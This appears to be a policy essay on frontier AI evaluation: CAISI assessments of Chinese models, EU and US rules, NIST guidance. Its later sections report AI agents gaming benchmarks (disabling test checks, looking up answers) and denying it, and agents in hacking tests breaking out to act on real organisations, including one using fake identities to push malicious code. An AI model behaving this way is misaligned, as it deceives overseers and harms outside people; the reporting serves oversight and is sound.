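| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | 13 benchmarks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | 8 benchmarks | No | No | No | Yes, with more questions |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | 9 benchmarks, at least 5 from 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
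| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | 9 benchmarks, 8 of them used for V4 Pro | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 2 hacking tests | No | No | Only during the hacking tests | No |

CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement in capability over DeepSeek V3.1. The two models scored the same on Cybench, though Kimi scored almost 14 points higher on CVE-Bench.

The political results are not comparable, as CAISI warned, because it had enlarged the question set. It reported that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, a share similar to R1-0528's, but only 7% in English. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* asserts that the overlap is growing with every new Chinese model, in English as well as Mandarin. Those figures don't support that, and the three 2026 reports contain no political results, an omission Khanna objected to in August 2026.

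For V4 Pro, CAISI combined the benchmarks into a single score using item response theory, which Ellison, Lee and colleagues applied to biology questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

Fitting this formula to all the results lets CAISI place models on one scale even if they were not all run on every test. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

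CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested about two months. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have dropped the ones on which V4 Pro did well. Its estimate still depended on the mix of subjects tested, because it combined uneven results into a single ability score. V4 Pro matched or beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in maths and on one science test, but fell far behind it in hacking, abstract reasoning and a private software test called PortBench.

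### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. It performed similarly overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similarly in hacking to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI used different hacking tasks and reached a similar estimate, putting GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models, according to The Decoder.

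CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on eight of the same tests with matching token budgets, so their scores are the most comparable of any in the series. GLM-5.2 led 75.3% to 73.6% on SWE-Bench Verified and trailed 41.7% to 43.8% on PortBench, but both gaps are within the margin of error. It was slightly ahead on all but one of the maths tests, but CAISI had used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and without it GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5–10% lower, which is more than its lead.

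GLM-5.2 did better on security than DeepSeek had. CAISI took 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, picked the one that worked best against each model on a practice set, and then used it on fresh scenarios. GLM-5.2 was not hijacked in any of them. Public attacks alone are a weak test, though. CAISI had earlier found that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks well but was hijacked far more often by new ones designed for it. CAISI therefore also ran software that searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open models did, but not as long as the closed American ones.

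GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI set without malicious framing. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. The biology test scored willingness and detail, not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer counted against the model as much as a detailed correct one.

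Kimi K3 followed six days later. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together before Moonshot released the weights, but the hosting arrangements limited them to a few hacking tests (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On ExploitBench, where models try to write attacks on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, which the strongest models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

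K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. The attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and the network had no defenders. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but with so few attempts, its true success rate could be well under 1% or as high as 45%.

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in its own report, where the 95% interval reached only to about 23%. The later joint report gave 24% and did not explain the change. The difference does not affect the ranking, but it raises a question about repeatability. Comparisons are more reliable when both scores come from the same report.

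### The case against CAISI

Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the harshest criticism of the first report, called it "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford has a stake in the argument, as someone who makes and publishes uncensored open models, but several of the criticisms deserve an answer.

One objection to CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek is that it left out open models such as Llama and Mistral, which might have been just as easy to jailbreak. CAISI did include one open American model, gpt-oss, but that is too few to tell whether DeepSeek's weaknesses come from being Chinese, from being open or from spending less on safety training. Tom's Hardware noted that the evaluation also left out DeepSeek's newer V3.2, though any evaluation of a developer that releases models so often will miss the latest one.

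Hartford also accuses CAISI of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends users' data to China, and running the downloaded weights, which sends nothing. The difference is important to buyers. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that CAISI ran downloaded weights on its own servers, so the results concern the model and are not evidence of how the app handles data. The published findings also did not include a backdoor.

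They may not apply to other companies' hosted versions either. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to several models. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed markedly from those of a mostly Western group of models, but a version of R1 hosted by Amazon showed no such difference. CAISI warns in the GLM-5.2 report that tests through a hosted service could give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

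In the safeguard tests described in that report, CAISI used the American closed models as the public gets them, with any extra filters their developers had installed, but ran the Chinese models with no added filters. Hartford did not mention this imbalance. CAISI's reason is that this is how each would normally be deployed. That is fair for measuring what a user can get a model to do, but less fair for comparing how well the companies trained their models, since a business hosting GLM-5.2 could add its own filters.

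The charge that CAISI's evaluations were promotional applies most strongly to the publicity around them. Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", but a 12-point lead in software engineering and a one-point lead on MMLU-Pro hardly amount to domination. The later reports are harder to dismiss as advertising, because in them CAISI reported that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its American rival and that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack. The greater political risk may be that some reports are never published. In the summer of 2026 the White House reportedly blocked some of CAISI's reports, a dispute best considered alongside that year's move to classified testing.

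### What open weights allow others to check

Hartford's last major complaint is that nobody can reproduce results from private benchmarks. This is true of PortBench, the hijacking and safeguard tests, and UK AISI's confidential tests.

Open weights make Chinese models easier to check on public benchmarks than American ones, because a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 stays the same, while a company can change a closed model behind its service. CAISI names the version of GLM-5.2 it ran, a compressed one that Z.ai itself appears to serve, along with the agent software and the token budgets. It also reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two benchmarks to make sure its set-up wasn't handicapping the model. A university with enough processors could try to reproduce CAISI's public-benchmark scores in the same way.

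Other governments have begun to test these models. Japan's AI safety institute published an evaluation of Z.ai's next open model, GLM-5.3, on 30 October 2026. It found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Because the weights are public, the institute did not need Z.ai's permission or a place in a testing programme. Attackers can also download the weights and remove the refusals that CAISI measured.

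## 2025 to 2026: laws that require evaluations but let developers choose the tests

A government needs either the developer's agreement or a law to test a closed model. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers to evaluate their most capable models, and three American states have passed laws on how large developers handle the most serious risks. These laws all let developers choose the tests.

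### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to do serious harm across the European market. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. A developer can try to show that its model is an exception, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add models below the threshold. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in Europe, wherever the company is based.

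These developers must evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", according to the text of *Article 55* published by the Future of Life Institute. They must also carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. These duties began on 2 August 2025. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

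It is hard for a test to be both standardised and state of the art. Laboratories need time to agree on a protocol, and by then the best testers may be using newer methods. For example, UK AISI's old token limit made newer models look much less capable than they were. A law that fixed such a limit in 2025 would have required everyone to use tests that underestimate newer models.

The EU AI Act does not specify an evaluation protocol. To show that it complies, a developer can follow an approved code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard written by a European standards body at the Commission's request. A developer that follows neither must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

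No harmonised standard for frontier models exists yet, so the code of practice is used instead. The standards bodies have worked mainly on the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and that work is also late. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission proposed delaying those rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, depending on whether the standards were ready.

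### What the Code of Practice asks for

The safety chapter of the July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer first writes a framework that divides each risk into levels, usually defined by what a model can do, and decides which levels it will accept. It then tests the model, compares the results with those levels and sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules.

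The Code requires testing methods to be at least state of the art, and they may include question sets, red-teaming and uplift studies. Results should be valid and reproducible. When eliciting a model's capabilities, testers must put in at least as much effort as a realistic attacker would, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. But the Code does not set a number of attempts, a token budget or a pass mark, so two careful developers can comply while running quite different tests.

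Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each risk. A developer can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception is reasonable, because few outside groups can run a serious biology or hacking evaluation, but a developer that didn't want outsiders could make a half-hearted search. The AI Office held a workshop on what evaluators' qualifications and independence should mean, and published the findings in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

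Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it. Meta must still comply with Article 55, and the Commission has told non-signatories to expect more requests for information.

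The reports go to the AI Office in confidence, and the public sees a summary at most. In November 2026, three campaign groups, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others signed an open letter to EU leaders objecting that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including evaluation results.

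### The AI Office's powers and their first use

Until August 2026 the Commission could only ask for access to models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access to a new model while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same for Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if necessary, once its powers began.

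Those powers began on 2 August. They are meant to escalate:

1. The AI Office can demand documents, such as test reports and technical descriptions.
2. If the documents are not enough, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can appoint outside experts and require access to the model, including its source code.
3. It can order the developer to comply or reduce a risk, and in serious cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.

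The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. Detailed rules on access, choosing experts and conducting cases took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The European Commission calls informal talks with developers its "first tool of choice", but says it may use its formal powers when talks are not enough. Its AI Office soon used those powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission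 was interested in how much access developers gave outside evaluators and how they acted on outside safety advice. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that she did not name the companies that received the requests.

The first hard case concerns accidents during testing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) first reported that the Commission was looking into both companies. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal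 requests. In November the Commission asked for more information, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their risk assessments.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such accidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, but Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If the narrower reading prevails, the Act will do little to regulate models before release, when developers run many of their most dangerous tests.

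Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had so far "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing their replies. It has not announced any compulsory model evaluations or fines under the new powers.

One reason for caution is limited staff. When the powers took effect, the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. In 2025 it also invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with assessing the risks the Code covers, including tools for evaluation. Another reason may be political. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face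 consequences.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called it the first state law aimed at potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days,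 and the law protects employees who report dangers.

An earlier California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, was much stricter. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the provisions that SB 53 dropped, including annual independent audits and some requirements to disclose testing. The earlier bill also allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation, which would be $50 million for a model whose compute cost $500 million. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

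SB 53 holds companies to their own published commitments, which gives them a reason to keep those commitments vague. For example, a developer that promises to run a randomised uplift trial on every model breaks the law if it skips one, and it could avoid much of that risk by promising only "appropriate testing".

Critics also doubt that anyone would notice if a developer broke its commitments. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. ARI also quotes Newsom's own verdict that the law "does a little, not enough".

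A more favourable account came a year after the law passed. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, written with twelve co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before regulating further. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check what they say. But the report also concludes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. That concedes much of ARI's point, since officials can't check a company's claims without people able to test them. The state also has to settle how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort the incident reports it receives. (Two people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, which the law regulates.)

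New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature originally passed would have made developers keep test records detailed enough for a third party to replicate the procedure, which was the closest any of these laws came to requiring reproducible tests. Before signing, Hochul agreed amendments that replaced most of the original text with wording modelled on California's SB 53.

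Illinois followed with SB 315. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups it with the California and New York measures as part of an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law on testing frontier models. Like the DNA-screening bills, any bills for such a law that are still pending in January 2027 will lapse.

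Of the bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would give the government the most control over the tests. It would set up a programme of standardised and classified testing in the Energy Department. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed, potentially including the model's weights. A developer that released a model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark, so a model with alarming results could still go on sale. By contrast, Executive Order 14409 only invites developers to submit their models for classified testing.

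The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, relies on private auditors. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Obernolte, 2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish information about it and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Larger developers would also need a published safety framework and an annual independent audit. The largest, probably about five companies, would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess them continuously.

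The licence is meant to keep out auditors who are incompetent or too close to their clients. The developer would still choose and pay its auditor, as companies do with financial auditors, so a strict firm might lose business to a lenient one. The bill tries to limit this by having the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, report every year on whether the auditors remain independent. Even a licensed auditor can confirm only that a company ran the tests in its framework and reported the results honestly, but has little basis for telling the company that it chose the wrong tests without an agreed standard for them.

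Unlike the state laws, the bill would also give the commerce secretary an emergency power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days, if the secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. The largest developers' auditors would have to refer such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Smaller developers would have no auditor with that duty, so the department would depend on their incident reports.

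Most of the controversy is about federal preemption of state law. The bill would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, including the main provisions of SB 53. Obernolte says a single national standard would prevent a "patchwork" of state rules. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the state rules would go immediately, whereas the market for auditors would take years to build. He also objects that developers would decide whether the benefits of releasing a high-risk model outweighed the dangers. The timing problem would be easy to fix, for example by keeping each state rule until its federal replacement was working. The question of who decides on release is harder, because a government that made the decision would need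 its own evidence about each model.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent public body instead. Their bill of 24 September would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed going further than the FRONTIER Act. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Evaluators on site could watch how a developer ran its tests and see models before release, so they would depend less on its reports. The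 outline is not a bill. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called it "regulatory capture". Anthropic could afford to comply with such rules more easily than a new competitor, but the power to block training would most affect the leading laboratories, including Anthropic.

### Who writes the test and what failure triggers

| Law or bill | Who chooses the tests | Who runs them | Who sees the results | What a bad result can trigger |
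|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Developer, guided by the Code | Developer and outside evaluators; the AI Office can run its own | AI Office; the public may get a summary | The developer's own limits; orders to reduce the risk or withdraw the model |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Developer | Developer; outsiders optional | The public gets a summary | Whatever the developer's framework promises |
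| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer | Developer; outsiders optional | The public gets a summary | Whatever the developer's framework promises |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (not passed) | Energy Department | Energy Department, with outside testers | Energy Department and the developer | Nothing automatic |
| FRONTIER Act (not passed) | Developer | Developer, with auditors checking larger companies | Auditors; the public gets reports | Suspension, if the risk is catastrophic and imminent |

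These laws fine developers for breaching a duty, for example by failing to report or ignoring their own framework, but not for having a model that turns out to have a dangerous ability. This is sensible, because a developer that could be fined for finding a danger would have good reason not to look for it. But it also means that a bad result leads to action only if the developer has promised to act or an official decides to intervene.

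### Should developers choose their own tests?

The main argument for letting developers choose the tests is that testing methods change faster than laws. Questions that separated strong models from weak ones in 2024 may be too easy now, and China's compulsory test still does not measure hacking ability. Developers could also train their models to pass a fixed official test. They know their models best and can test them throughout training, whereas officials usually see a finished model for a few weeks.

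The main argument against letting developers choose the tests is that nobody can compare the results. Suppose one developer reports that its model solved 65% of a set of hacking tasks, counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. Another reports 40% on the same set, with one attempt per task. The first model would look more dangerous, even though it might succeed on only one attempt in ten, compared with four in ten for the second. Both developers could have used respectable methods and reported them honestly. In practice they would probably have used different tasks as well, and a regulator would have no way to convert one score into the other.

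A developer with something to hide can also use this freedom to choose a weak test. The Code's elicitation requirements make this harder, but a regulator has to know the field well to recognise when a test is too weak. For example, V4 Pro looked much closer to the American frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose than on those CAISI chose.

A regulator could partly reconcile these arguments by requiring every developer to run a small common set of tests with the same settings, replacing the questions often, and leaving the rest of the evaluation to the developer. The common tests would allow comparisons, while developers could adopt new methods in their own tests. The Energy Department could do this under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The AI Office could also write a common set, but the Act provides for compulsory evaluations when there are doubts about compliance or a systemic risk to investigate,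 not as a routine step before every release. The Office would therefore need developers to cooperate, or a future code or standard that named the tests, to make regular comparisons.

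## 2025 to 2026: written rules for measurement, and models that undermine the results

Regulators need a written procedure if they want every developer to run the same tests with the same settings. NIST published its first guidance devoted to this in early 2026, in two non-binding documents. NIST AI 800-2 covers how to run automated benchmarks and report the scores, and NIST AI 800-3 covers the statistics.

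### How to run a benchmark

NIST released AI 800-2 as a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. Its three parts cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST called the practices preliminary and asked readers which were established and which were emerging.

In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed a guide for independent testers that builds on the NIST draft and often refers readers to it for more detail. The guide's main steps are:

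1. Before running anything, write down the purpose of the test and exactly what it should measure.
2. Choose a benchmark. Read some of the questions, check that they are neither too easy nor too hard for the models, and consider whether the models may have seen them in training.
3. Decide on the prompts, settings, number of attempts and marking rules.
4. Improve the prompts and settings on one set of questions, and take the final score from another.
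5. Do a small run to catch faults, then the full test. Keep complete logs and record the versions of the model and the code.
6. Read transcripts, especially of failures and odd results, and report the score with its margin of error.

Testers need separate questions for tuning and for the final score. If they try 20 prompts and report the best score on the same questions, that score is partly due to luck. The Network calls reusing questions this way one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70–80% of the benchmark and keeping 20–30% for the final score.

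That protection makes the score less precise. If a tester keeps back a quarter of a 200-question benchmark, the final score is based on 50 questions. A result of 70% then has a 95% interval of about 57% to 83%, compared with 64% to 76% for all 200. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb. A tester with a short benchmark may do better to tune on questions from another source.

The Network's advice leaves out red-teaming and uplift studies, and refers readers to other documents, including the NIST draft, for problems specific to testing agents. The written rules are therefore most detailed for the simpler tests, even though governments rely on red-teaming, uplift studies and agent testing to assess the most serious dangers. NIST expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later.

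### What a score measures

NIST AI 800-3, published in February 2026, gives testers ways to estimate both benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in the set) and generalised accuracy (performance on all questions of that kind).

Suppose two models each score 80% on the same 100 questions. Model A always gets the same 80 right and the same 20 wrong. Model B has an 80% chance of getting any question right, so it misses different ones each time. Testers then run the benchmark ten times and calculate 95% intervals:

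| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | Exactly 80% | About 77.5% to 82.5% |
| Generalised accuracy | About 72% to 88% | About 77.5% to 82.5% |

Model A gets the same score on every run, so the testers know its benchmark accuracy exactly. But it might answer 75 or 85 of a different 100 questions correctly, and repeating the original 100 won't reduce that uncertainty. Model B's ten runs amount to 1,000 separate chances to succeed or fail, which narrows both intervals.

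Real models fall between these extremes. In NIST's example from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Across repeated runs, they answered each table question more consistently, like Model A, than each logic question, where they were more like Model B. Repeated runs would therefore help more with the logic task, and extra questions would help more with the table task.

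NIST proposes separating these two kinds of variation with a generalised linear mixed model, which resembles the item response theory that CAISI used for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On data from 22 models, it gave similar scores to plain averaging, with narrower margins of error. The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions about the questions, and testers can only partly check those assumptions.

The technique also helps testers find faulty questions. On the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how hard each question was for the models. Either models and people differ in what is hard for them, or some of the labels were wrong.

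The difference between Models A and B also matters to anyone who wants to use an AI agent. An employer could learn which jobs not to give A, but could never be sure that B would get a particular job right. An average score of 80% does not show this difference. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gave NIST findings on the reliability of agents, which the researchers considered directly relevant to the draft.

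### Blind tests and formal standards

NIST also began running its own tests on unseen data. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), dated 24 July, describes a voluntary programme in which NIST provides the data, measures and scoring, so participants' results are comparable. NIST keeps the data in a closed environment so that it does not leak into training.

The programme is narrow so far. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the programme's first three tasks all involve analysing images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Officials would learn little from good results about whether a model could attack a network or help someone make a weapon, though NIST plans to add more tasks.

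In August NIST published another draft, AI 200-2, which takes almost the opposite approach. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), by ANSI, which coordinates American standards work, describes the draft's four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of all using one test. A hospital that used this method could get a test well suited to its own work, but could not compare its scores with those of a hospital that had built a different test.

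Formal international standards do not yet fill the gap. ISO and IEC, two of the main international standards bodies, have a joint committee on AI. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), covers how an organisation should manage its AI systems, not how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. The European harmonised standard that the AI Act anticipates does not exist yet. The Network's advice is the nearest thing to an international procedure. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls it the Network's first best-practice document.

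### How often agents cheat

A careful procedure can still give a wrong result if the model finds a shortcut. CAISI searched its past tests of AI agents for cheating and published its findings in November 2025. It defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers built it. The definition applies whether or not the model "knew" it was breaking a rule, because the score is misleading either way.

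CAISI had far too many transcripts for people to read, so it used three language models as reviewers. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the method. Each model received the transcript, the intended solution and a list of known kinds of cheating with examples, and rated its confidence that cheating had occurred from 1 to 10. CAISI counted cases whose ratings averaged at least 5.

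| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of all attempts that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | Looked up answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Found newer code that already contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Disabled checks in the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | Crashed the target instead of exploiting the specified flaw | 4.8% |

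These are minimum figures, since the reviewers may have missed cases. Most are too small to change an average much, except the CVE-Bench figure. GPT-5 and Opus 4 scored only about one percentage point apart on that benchmark in CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, so their order could reverse if one model cheated at that rate and the other did not.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers hacking tests with written limits on what the model could do. UK AISI measured attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded, and found that every model it checked had tried at least some of the time. The institute reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a score and, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results.

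Asking the models whether they had cheated was not a reliable check, because they did not consistently admit to attempts and described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Reading their step-by-step reasoning was not enough either, because it often did not mention the shortcut. Some models considered in their reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. CAISI's *Background* cites an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. UK AISI found no such trend in its tests and thinks developers' training methods matter more. The two results are compatible, because a strong model does not need to cheat on a task it can solve.

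Testers can remove many of the opportunities to cheat. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the centre now runs coding tests offline and limits hacking tests to approved websites. The centre also rewrote unclear instructions. On CVE-Bench, it had told models not to look up "any additional information" about a flaw. This ruled out reading the target's source code, which a human researcher would normally do. The new rule allows models to read the source code but bans looking up details of the flaw or ready-made attacks.

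These choices need to be part of the published method. SWE-bench Verified's documentation did not clearly specify a preferred set-up, so CAISI learned from other testers' transcripts that it had been running the benchmark with internet access while they had been running it without.

### The tests that reached real people

In its July report, UK AISI described a hacking task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's own evaluation systems. It did no damage, and the institute strengthened those systems. Strengthening them could not protect people outside them, and a more serious incident began within days of publication.

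UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two simulated networks, on which the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times. The institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access, which was standard in its hacking tests, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, agents went beyond their task and acted on real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July.

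| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. UK AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and the institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

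The table is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere. The institute had set up some runs wrongly, so the agent believed it could not solve the task without going outside the intended limits. In other runs, agents broke the limits even with correct instructions. The runs were also not independent repeats of the same test. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left behind.

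Companies had similar accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in hacking evaluations that the same outside partner had built. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

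Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. In August it found the fourth, which dated from January 2026, in transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, but found no further cases as serious. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, so a lack of reported incidents at other developers may mean only that nobody has searched for them.

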